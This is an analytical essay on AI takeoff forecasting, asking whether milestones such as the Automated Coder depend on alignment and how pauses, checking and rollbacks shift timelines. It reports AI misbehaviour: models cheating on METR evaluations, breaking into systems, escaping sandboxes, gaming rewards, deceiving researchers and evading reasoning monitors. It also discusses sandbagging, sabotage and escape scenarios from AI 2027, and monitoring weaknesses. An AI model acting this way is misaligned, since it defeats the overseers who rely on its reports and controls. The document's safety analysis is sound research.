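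A definition can be vague without being biased towards aligned AI. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that "virtually all cognitive tasks" is useless as a threshold unless someone says what "virtually" means. The reader compared using it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" the speed of light, since 99 per cent of light speed is much harder to reach than 98 per cent. Forecasters could argue for years over whether an AI had passed such a milestone, but they would be arguing about its abilities rather than whether it was aligned.

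Self-sufficient AI, which could keep growing its own population without humans, is a less vague milestone. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible within five to ten years. The milestone doesn't depend on the AIs' goals, because AIs that could outlive humanity might not want to.

She offers it as a replacement for arguments about whether artificial general intelligence already exists. Cotra quotes OpenAI's definition of that term, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is harder to classify. "Highly autonomous" could mean that a system *can* work without supervision, which is an ability, or that people *let* it, which depends on whether they trust it. A very capable AI that its developer kept locked in a test environment would meet the definition on the first reading but not the second.

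### Whether a company would rely on the AI

The Automated Coder milestone has the same ambiguity, which matters more here because many takeoff forecasts start from it. The AI Futures Project has published two tests for the milestone.

The December 2025 version, from the AI Futures Project's account of its model, compares productivity. If a company replaced all its human coders with Automated Coders running on 5 per cent of its computing power, its project would have to go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

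In the later version, from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) sets the milestone at the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, if forced to choose. The AI Futures Project kept this wording in its next update and specified that the company is the leading AI company.

The two tests will often give the same answer, but they differ if the company doesn't trust the AI. Let *q*(AI) be the value of the work that AI coders would do alone, and *q*(human) the value of the work that human coders would do alone. The AI passes the productivity test when

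*q*(AI) ≥ *q*(human).

A company making the choice would also consider what could go wrong if no engineer checked the AI's code. The AI might leave itself a back door into the company's systems, for example, or sabotage experiments. If *d* is the harm the company expects, the AI passes the second test only when

*q*(AI) − *d* ≥ *q*(human).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human coders alone would produce work worth 100 and AI coders alone would produce work worth 130, so the AI passes the productivity test. If the company expects the AI to cause 50 in harm, relying on it is worth only 80, and the company keeps its engineers. An equally capable AI that the company trusted completely would pass both tests.

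The value of *d* depends on what the company believes, which may be wrong. A misaligned AI could pass the second test by hiding its goals well, and an aligned AI that the company wrongly distrusts could fail. The test therefore measures the company's trust in the AI, and it detects misalignment only as well as the company does.

It is hard to know how large *d* would be in practice. A company that had laid off its software engineers would still have researchers and managers, some of whom could check the most important code. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra described the problem of deciding when to rely on AI outputs, since checking everything slows the work down but people who stop checking give the AIs the power to take over.

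Recent events at OpenAI suggest that distrust can reduce a company's use of AI without ending it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July 2026 the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with heavy restrictions. The computing power going to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, fell sharply while teams adapted, even though the models were no less capable than before. Yet OpenAI's researchers did not go back to writing code by hand. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. The company's *d* was evidently large enough to change how it used its agents, but far too small to make it stop using them.

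Another reader raised a more basic problem with the choice test on the AI Futures Project's blog, which is that no company actually faces the choice. A company that lost either its engineers or its AI tools would fall behind its competitors, unless it was already far past the milestone and hardly needed the engineers. The reader described a range of possibilities, in which laying off every engineer could be a catastrophe for the company, a manageable setback, or something it had already done because their work was no longer worth their wages. The test's wording doesn't specify where in that range the milestone falls. The reply on the blog acknowledged the weakness and said the group had considered various alternatives, "which all seemed worse".

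Another reader suggested counting the milestone as reached when a company's spending on AI reaches some fraction of its payroll. Outsiders could check this more easily than a hypothetical choice, and labour laws, which affect layoffs, would distort it less. But a company also spends less on AI it doesn't trust, so the new test would still depend on alignment.

Cotra's research parity, the point where removing the AIs would hurt research more than removing the humans, has a similar problem. If a company has a very capable AI but confines it to minor tasks out of distrust, removing it would make little difference. Parity therefore depends on how much people use AI as well as how good it is. Her research adequacy milestone is closer to a pure test of ability, because it concerns what AIs would do working alone.

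Forecasters can make the milestone independent of alignment again by rewording it slightly to assume the company is certain the AI will do its best, which sets *d* to zero. The productivity test needs the same assumption, because an AI that deliberately wrote bad code would not be productive, however well it could program. Aligned and misaligned coders of equal skill would then get the same result.

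### Work under human direction

OpenAI's milestones for automated research explicitly mention humans. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* recounts that in October 2025 chief executive Sam Altman called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defines the research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

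"Under human direction" may simply limit how much ability the milestone requires, since an intern has to do the tasks it receives but doesn't have to choose them. The phrase may also require the intern to be obedient, at least while people are watching, because a system that openly ignored instructions would be a poor intern however skilled it was. On this reading, a misaligned AI that did its assignments would still pass, whatever its final goal.

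OpenAI's evidence doesn't separate ability from obedience either. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and it sorted the tasks by how long a human would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The published figure counts all interventions together, whether they corrected an honest mistake or stopped an agent from doing something it shouldn't. OpenAI does note that agents need more human steering as tasks become more complex.

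OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning accounts for very little of what the agents write.

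The wording of OpenAI's goal for 2028 could separate aligned from misaligned takeoffs. OpenAI wants "an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision", while the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher makes human researchers obsolete. A misaligned AI that escaped its supervisors, copied itself to other computers and continued to do excellent AI research there would count as a superhuman AI researcher. Whether it counted as OpenAI's automated researcher would depend on whether "can work under human supervision" means that it has the skills to do so or that it accepts supervision. If it means the latter, the world could reach superintelligence without ever reaching OpenAI's milestone.

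OpenAI has good reason to include supervision, because it is describing something it wants to build, and a company's target should include the conditions that make the product worth having. OpenAI says that whether and how to proceed must depend on its ability to preserve human control. But a forecaster who wants to predict when AI will have a given ability, whatever the AI's goals, should leave those conditions out.

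### World output

Other tests of takeoff measure the economy. The best known comes from a 2018 blog post by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this test at length.

If output grows at a rate *g* each year, it doubles in four years when

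(1 + *g*)⁴ = 2,

which makes *g* about 19 per cent. Doubling in one year takes growth of 100 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, the starting rate in Christiano's own example, output takes about 23 years to double. A takeoff is slow on this test if the world spends enough time at intermediate growth rates for a four-year doubling to finish first. It is fast if growth jumps past them. Planned Obsolescence notes that Davidson's work on takeoff speeds and a model from the research group Epoch also measure takeoff by economic output.

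Christiano expects the intermediate period because he thinks people will build very powerful AI before incredibly powerful AI. Developers try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should improve fairly steadily, and slightly weaker systems should already transform the economy. If he is right, the four-year doubling would come before any AI could take over the world. It would then happen in both aligned and misaligned takeoffs, unless people distrusted the AIs too much to use them.

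Yudkowsky's main prediction in the exchange is instead that the economy keeps growing at about 5 per cent a year until "everybody falls over dead" within seconds and the AI turns the world into paperclips. At that rate, output takes about 14 years to double, so the world would not be close to a four-year doubling when the AI killed everyone.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why growth would stay low for so long. Some apply whatever the AI's goals are. He argues that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so an AI that could do it in an hour would change little. An AI might also learn to drive safely years before regulators allowed it on the roads. Another reason applies only to misaligned AI. He expects that an AI able to hide most of its activity, but not all of it, would wait and conceal what it can do to avoid being caught.

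Whether Yudkowsky's misaligned takeoff ever passes the one-year threshold depends on what counts as output. He is willing to count an AI consuming and transforming the solar system over a few days as a one-year doubling, in which case the world passes the one-year threshold and skips the four-year one. But economists normally value output at the prices people pay for it. If a paperclip-making AI has killed everyone, no one is left to buy anything, so output by that measure would fall to zero and the takeoff would pass neither threshold.

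An aligned superintelligence could arrive just as suddenly, while growth was still 5 per cent. But people would still be alive to buy what it made, and output might double within a year. So two AIs equally able to build factories and spacecraft could get different results on the same economic test.

GDP may be a poor measure of takeoff even without such a sudden ending. Growth is a late effect of AI, because companies have to design products, build factories and replace older equipment before new abilities show up in the statistics. Taking power might need less time and fewer machines. A single system might cost too much to run as a replacement for most workers but still be good enough at politics to control a government. It might not need that control at first. If it persuaded the people in charge that it was safe, it could gain power gradually while its critics lost influence.

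European expansion is a partial precedent. European states controlled most of the Americas and many of the world's sea routes before industrialisation greatly increased the growth of world output, so someone watching only world output would have noticed the change in power very late. The comparison is loose, partly because some of their economies were already growing fast by the standards of the time.

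A misaligned takeoff could also pass both economic thresholds in the order Christiano describes. Suppose a misaligned AI secretly gains control of a government but still needs human workers and customers for a decade. It would have reason to let the economy grow while it builds robots. Output might double over four years and later double again in one year. The takeoff would count as slow, even though people had lost control before the first doubling began. Passing the thresholds therefore isn't a sign that the AI is aligned, and the economy might miss them even if AI were able to transform it.

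Revenue combines the problems of economic tests with those of tests based on trust, because it depends on customers being willing to pay. A misaligned AI that took what it needed would not need revenue. One simple method that the AI Futures Project describes is to extrapolate the revenue of AI companies until it makes up most of the world economy. In December 2025 the leading companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and this was growing about 4.1-fold annually, which would bring it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gives the method some weight but finds it unclear what level of revenue would count as artificial general intelligence.

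### Ability and measured ability

Even if a milestone's definition is neutral, someone has to find out whether an AI has passed it. The date *T*₂ when an AI first has the required ability may be quite different from the date when evaluators conclude that it does. The AI's goals can affect when evaluators reach that conclusion, even if they don't affect *T*₂.

The clearest recent case is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR wanted to estimate the model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task that an AI has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The length is how long the task takes a skilled human, not how long the AI can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. An AI with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, but it would fail about half of such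 tasks.

To estimate the horizon, METR gives the AI software tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve to the results. A simple form of the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β],

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the horizon. The results on the longest tasks have a large influence on *h* for a strong model, because those are the tasks it might fail.

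GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a secret set of tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup, and the estimate depended heavily on how it scored those runs:

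| How METR scored runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the results to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. The lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest, 270 hours, is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

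None of the three methods cleanly measures what the model could do if it tried to solve the tasks honestly. Counting a run as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a bug, which is a real skill but not the one the task was meant to test. Leaving the run out avoids both errors, but METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide confidence interval.

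METR warned that it did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

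This kind of cheating is misalignment in the broad sense, since the developers wanted the model to solve the tasks within the rules. The three scoring methods disagree only because the model cheated, and they would have given the same figure for an equally skilled model that never did. The cheating may not reflect a lasting goal, though, since METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

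The difference is large enough to affect forecasts of takeoff. The AI Futures Project extrapolates METR's time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, and Kokotajlo estimates that horizons currently double about every four months. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or roughly 18 months at that pace. The forecast would not move by exactly that amount, because the group uses many models and focuses on the horizon for 80 per cent success. But a forecaster with only this result would be uncertain by roughly 18 months about how far along the trend the model was.

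A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case evaluators would recognise a milestone later than an AI actually reached it.

Evaluators can misjudge a model's alignment as well as its ability, which affects the milestones based on trust. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become *more* worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. A company that saw the same clean record might trust its AI enough to lay off its engineers. It would then pass the Automated Coder milestone on the choice test because its AI had become better at hiding misalignment.

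### The milestones compared

| Milestone or measure | What it tests | Can alignment status change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, productivity test | Whether AI coders alone match human coders alone | No, provided the test assumes that the AI tries |
| Automated Coder, choice test | Whether a company would sooner lose its engineers than its AI | Yes, if the company suspects misalignment |
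| TED-AI and superintelligence | Which jobs the AI could do, and how well | No, if "could" means "would succeed if it tried" |
| Self-sufficient AI | Whether AIs could survive and grow without humans | No |
| OpenAI's artificial general intelligence | Whether autonomous systems outperform humans at most valuable work | Only if "autonomous" means that people let the AI work alone |
| Research parity | Whether research would lose more without AIs than without humans | Yes, because people use an AI less if they distrust it |
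| Automated research intern | Whether the AI can do set research tasks under human direction | Yes, if the AI openly refuses direction and the definition requires obedience |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Whether the AI can do research under human supervision | Yes, if the AI escapes and the definition requires it to accept supervision |
| Four-year doubling of world output | Whether growth averages about 19 per cent for four years | Yes, if a takeover comes first |
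| One-year doubling of world output | Whether growth reaches 100 per cent in a year | Yes, if the AI's production after a takeover doesn't count as output |
| METR's time horizon | How long a task the AI completes half the time | Yes, if the AI cheats or underperforms on purpose |

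## Does alignment change the gaps while humans still direct AI development?

Alignment can affect when a milestone is reached even if the milestone's definition doesn't depend on alignment. Early in takeoff, people choose the research projects, own the computers and can switch the AIs off. Alignment therefore affects the dates through both what the AIs do and how people react to them, and people's reactions probably matter more.

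### Research divided by speed

The gap between two milestones depends on how much research separates them and how fast that research goes:

*T*₂ − *T*₁ = *R* ÷ *s*.

Here *R* is the research needed, in months of full-speed work, and *s* is the effective speed as a fraction of full speed. If 18 months of full-speed research separate two milestones and the work runs at half speed, the gap is 36 months. If the speed changes along the way, as it usually does, the gap ends when the research done since the first milestone adds up to *R*.

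*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) forecasts its gaps in much this way. It estimates how long each stage would take if only humans worked on the software, then shortens that time according to how much AI would speed up the work. It measures this speedup with a *progress multiplier*. A company with a multiplier of 1.5 makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

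The multiplier includes the time that experiments take, so adding AI workers raises it less than one might expect. At one point in the scenario, 300,000 copies of an AI each think about 50 times as fast as a human, but the company's algorithmic progress is only about 50 times faster because it doesn't have enough computing power for all the experiments.

### What slows the research down

People who don't fully trust an AI check its work, and the next experiment may have to wait until they finish. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, staff at the company OpenBrain need several days to double-check what one of its AIs, Agent-3, does in one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a day of AI work takes three days to check, that people check 22 per cent of it, and that research stops while they do. Each day of AI work then takes 1.66 days on average, including checks, and research runs at about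 60 per cent of full speed.

Checking takes up a larger share of research time as AIs get faster. If the AI did the same work in a tenth of a day and people checked as slowly as before, each piece of work would take 0.76 days instead of 0.1. Research would run at 13 per cent of its speed without checking. It would still go about twice as fast as with the slower AI, but the company would lose most of the benefit of a tenfold improvement. The company could check less, hire more people or have other AIs do the checking. OpenBrain uses Agent-2 to supervise Agent-3, which keeps the humans' workload manageable but leaves a less capable system checking the work of a more capable one.

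Using AI to check models' output takes computing power that could otherwise go to research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that runs simple detectors on everything a model writes and sends anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

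A company using its entire fixed supply of chips to run monitored models would have to cut that use by a sixth to make room for the monitors (1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.83). Research would probably slow by less than that. In Gan's model, research speed depends on computing power raised to the exponent ε. With an invented ε of 0.5, speed falls to √0.83, or 91 per cent, which stretches an 18-month gap to just under 20 months. By this estimate, automated monitoring slows research much less than waiting for humans does.

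A pause sets *s* to zero for the work it covers. A rollback, in which a company discards a recent model or returns to an earlier copy of it, undoes research the company has already done. The setback may be shorter than the time that research took, because people keep their code and what they learned from the failure.

A misaligned AI might also slow research by *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 sandbags on the small part of alignment research that might expose it, and on capability research that would lead to its replacement. It does most other tasks as instructed, because people would notice if it stopped being useful and would train that behaviour away. *AI 2027* leaves open whether Agent-4 would need to sandbag even this much. (The next section discusses reasons an AI might have of its own not to build a successor.) Nobody seems to have measured how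 much sabotage would slow real research, so any figure is a guess.

Selective sabotage might even shorten the gap. A misaligned AI would let capability research go on at full speed while sabotaging the alignment research that could have persuaded people to stop. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 knows what evidence would make its overseers "slam the brakes" and makes sure they never see it. An aligned AI would report that evidence, and people might then pause.

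Sabotage is the only delay that comes from the AI's goals. People cause the others, and they can act only on what they know or suspect, so they may treat an aligned AI the same way as a misaligned one that behaves equally well.

### A worked example

Suppose that 18 months of full-speed research separate two milestones. All the numbers in this example are invented.

In one takeoff, the AI is misaligned and nobody notices. The company trusts it and doesn't slow down to check its work, but the AI slows research to 90 per cent of full speed by withholding effort. The gap, which would be 18 months at full speed, is 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 months.

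In another takeoff, the AI is aligned, but the company can't be sure of that, so it checks the AI's work. This slows research to 60 per cent of full speed and lengthens the gap from 18 months to 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 months.

The AI in a third takeoff is misaligned and works at full speed for six months before the company catches it. The company throws away three months of progress, pauses for four months and then continues at 60 per cent speed with careful checking. It still has 15 months of research to do after the pause, so the gap is

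6 + 4 + 15 ÷ 0.6 = 35 months.

The aligned takeoff is therefore slower than one misaligned takeoff and faster than the other. The order depends on whether people detect the misalignment and what they do next. If the company caught the AI after six months but needed no pause and threw nothing away, the gap would be 6 + 12 ÷ 0.6 = 26 months, shorter than the aligned takeoff's 30.

The third takeoff takes 17 months longer than it would at full speed. The pause adds only four of those months. The rollback adds five, because the company has to redo three months of research at 60 per cent speed. Checking the remaining 12 months of research adds the other eight, twice as many as the pause, though news reports would probably concentrate on the pause.

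The example also compares companies that behave differently, which hides the effect of alignment itself. Holding the company's behaviour fixed gives a fairer comparison:

| | No checking | Checking at 60 per cent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 18 months | 30 months |
| Misaligned AI that withholds a tenth of its effort and is never caught | 20 months | 33 months |

The aligned AI is two or three months faster in both columns, while checking adds 12 or 13 months in both rows. Aligned takeoffs would therefore be slower on average only if aligned AIs came mostly from cautious companies, or if misaligned AIs usually went undetected at careless ones. Both seem plausible, but in both cases the company's caution causes most of the delay.

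### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the most detailed attempt to imagine the same takeoff with aligned and with misaligned AI. Its story splits in October 2027, after OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives then votes on whether to keep using it.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve its own interests, and an AI descended from Agent-5 kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts the link that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, and the isolated copies contradict one another when researchers question them. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, restarts older models and develops a new series, Safer-1 to Safer-4.

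| Milestone | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | No separate date |
| Better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task | No separate date | February 2028 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Public release of a superhuman AI | Mid-2028 | May 2028 |

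("Superhuman coder" is the scenario's older name for roughly what the AI Futures Project now calls the Automated Coder.)

Both endings contain the same kinds of threshold, though the gap from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence is four months in one and eight in the other. This pattern fits the thesis, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alignment. The committee faces the same misaligned AI and the same suspicious evidence in both endings and votes differently, and that policy decision starts the delay.

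Most of the delay also comes before OpenBrain has an aligned AI. According to *AI 2027*, Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it reasons in readable English so that people can catch it plotting. This makes it less capable, and it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-2, the first aligned model in the series, arrives in January 2028, and superintelligence follows three months later. The race ending also has a three-month gap, between Agent-4 in September and superintelligence in December. The four-month delay is about how long OpenBrain takes to replace Agent-4 with an AI it can trust.

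The slowdown ending also gives OpenBrain help that it lacks in the other ending. The US government has OpenBrain's American rivals sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, and hundreds of additional alignment researchers join the project. Without this help, the delay from replacing Agent-4 would presumably have been longer.

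A longer slowdown at OpenBrain might still have barely delayed the world's first superintelligence, because the company's Chinese rival, DeepCent, catches up by December 2027. In February 2028, DeepCent's misaligned AI speeds up research 150-fold, compared with 200-fold for OpenBrain's Safer-3. If OpenBrain had stopped at Safer-3, DeepCent would probably have reached superintelligence soon afterwards.

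The authors also wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them at each step. They then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to remain in control from the same starting point. Because the slowdown had to end well, its dates are not an estimate of how long a typical aligned takeoff would last. The authors also thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the scenario, so a four-month difference is small compared with their uncertainty.

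*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, praises the scenario as a whole but considers only the race ending realistic. It says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". The essay gives the author's own views and does not speak for all of MIRI.

Two of the objections directly concern the dates. One is that competitors will overtake a side that stops and rolls back its models. The other is that even if America and China both paused, people who wanted to go faster would take models to other countries and start projects there. If so, a rollback would change *who* reaches superintelligence without delaying it much. The author thinks only a worldwide moratorium would be likely to work, and that agreeing on one would be extremely hard.

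The other objection is that shutting Agent-4 down would be harder than the story suggests. Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might switch it off, so it would escape from its data centre as a precaution. If the company then went back to older models, the most capable AI would still be outside its control. In terms of the worked example, the company would have caught the misaligned AI but could not make it pause.

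The same essay calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" in general. Wars, scandals and sudden laws can slow AI development by more than lucky breakthroughs can speed it up, so a scenario without them will tend to reach its milestones too early. Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, partly agreed in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast. He thought the group should perhaps have included more "crazy things happening", although any particular one would be unlikely. This criticism applies to both endings, so it casts more doubt on the individual dates than on how the dates differ between the endings.

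### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have since begun to pause real work after their models misbehaved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its security and monitoring. It held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

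The pause covered only part of the company's work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't say how long the delays were.

Some of the delay would have happened even with an aligned model. OpenAI was also preparing to release Astra, which could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model with that ability needs safeguards against malicious users, who might trick it into helping them even if its goals are exactly what OpenAI intended.

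OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release although it considered Astra its most aligned model. In one test based on the July break-in, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. The better-aligned model faced stricter precautions than its predecessor because it was more capable. If alignment and ability both improve with each generation, the delays could grow even as the models behave better.

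OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the restart on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments and fixed the flaws the agents found. It also barred the models from the internet, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Such changes could keep slowing some research after a pause ends, much as checking does in the worked example.

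Anthropic's delays varied more. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists measures the company took after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks for training models) for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments stayed off while staff reviewed them by hand or improved the monitoring.

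Anthropic had already rolled back a model on a small scale in February. While training Claude Mythos Preview, it noticed the model writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" and collecting rewards for honesty by piling on disclaimers. It returned to a copy of the model from before it had learned these habits, losing three days of training, and changed the environments so that the model would not learn them again. The three-month rollback in the worked example is about thirty times as long. Anthropic lost little time because it noticed the problem quickly, and it would have lost much more if the behaviour had gone unnoticed until the end of training.

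In April, Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use, including broken tasks and tasks that models could cheat on. Training didn't stop for the whole month. Some of the repairs probably improved capability too, since a model learns little that is useful from a task it can't solve or can pass by cheating. Alignment work can therefore make up for some of the time it takes.

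A freeze or a pause can also take people away from other work. That spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security. The company doesn't say how much research it lost as a result.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model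 had not met safety standards. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

This is the closest real example so far of a company finding misalignment and giving up a more capable system because of it. But customers waited only about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra than they would have under the planned October release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

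The delay to the milestones could be even shorter, or zero, because unreleased AIs also count toward them. Cancelling a release delays a milestone only if the company also stops improving the model or using it for research.

Release dates can mislead about when an AI reached a milestone. OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls it the company's first "externally released" model to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached the threshold earlier.

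The extra weeks also did not produce a clearly better-aligned model than the one OpenAI was already selling. In the system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra might compare more favourably with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the results that thezvi quotes compare it only with GPT-6 Astra.

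### How much time did the companies lose?

OpenAI's two main training pauses add up to 25 days. Even if all its research had stopped for that long, the delay would have been less than 5 per cent of the 18 months that the AI Futures Project estimates between Automated Coder and TED-AI. Forecasters would struggle to notice a delay that short. Changes without a start and end date, such as tighter restrictions and slower approval of new training environments, may delay research more.

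The pauses were also partial. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that neither company came close to the general, lasting halt that campaigners want. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 around the time it announced its pause, and OpenAI was about to release Astra. The companies could still release models that had finished training while they stopped work on later ones.

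A company's pause also doesn't stop its rivals. If the leading company is three months ahead and pauses for two, it probably stays ahead and reaches the next milestone two months late. If it pauses for six, a rival gets there first, three months after the leader would have. As long as rivals continue at the same speed, the delay can't exceed the leader's advantage over the next company. When several companies are almost level, even a long pause at one of them may hardly delay the milestone.

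This gives companies a reason to keep pauses short. Anthropic once promised to stop training powerful models if it could not control them, but weakened that commitment in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner was more hopeful about OpenAI's August pause in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of pausing for a fixed period. The length of a pause may still depend as much on market pressure as on how badly the company's models behaved.

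We have no aligned takeoff to compare with this one, which is the biggest weakness in the evidence. To find out how much misalignment delayed OpenAI or Anthropic, we would have to know how quickly each company would have progressed with equally capable AIs that never cheated or broke into anything. With such AIs, a company might have avoided the weeks it spent on pauses, but it might still have done much of the same monitoring because it could not have been sure that its models were aligned.

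The cases are also a biased sample, because a company pauses only when it finds a problem, and undetected misalignment would look like uninterrupted progress. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this.

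## Would a misaligned AI hesitate to build a more capable successor?

People cause most of the delays early in takeoff, but a misaligned AI might also cause one by hesitating to build a more capable successor, because a successor with different goals could threaten it as well as humans. Takeoff would then slow down at the stage where forecasters usually expect it to speed up. Instrumental convergence implies that more intelligence is useful for almost any goal, but the AI would benefit only if the successor kept the AI's goal.

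### Salib's argument

Salib, a law professor, makes the fullest case that a misaligned AI would hesitate in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He applies the familiar argument that humans should fear a misaligned superintelligence to an AI deciding whether to build one. He uses "fears" metaphorically, to mean that an AI that plans well enough would act as if it had them.

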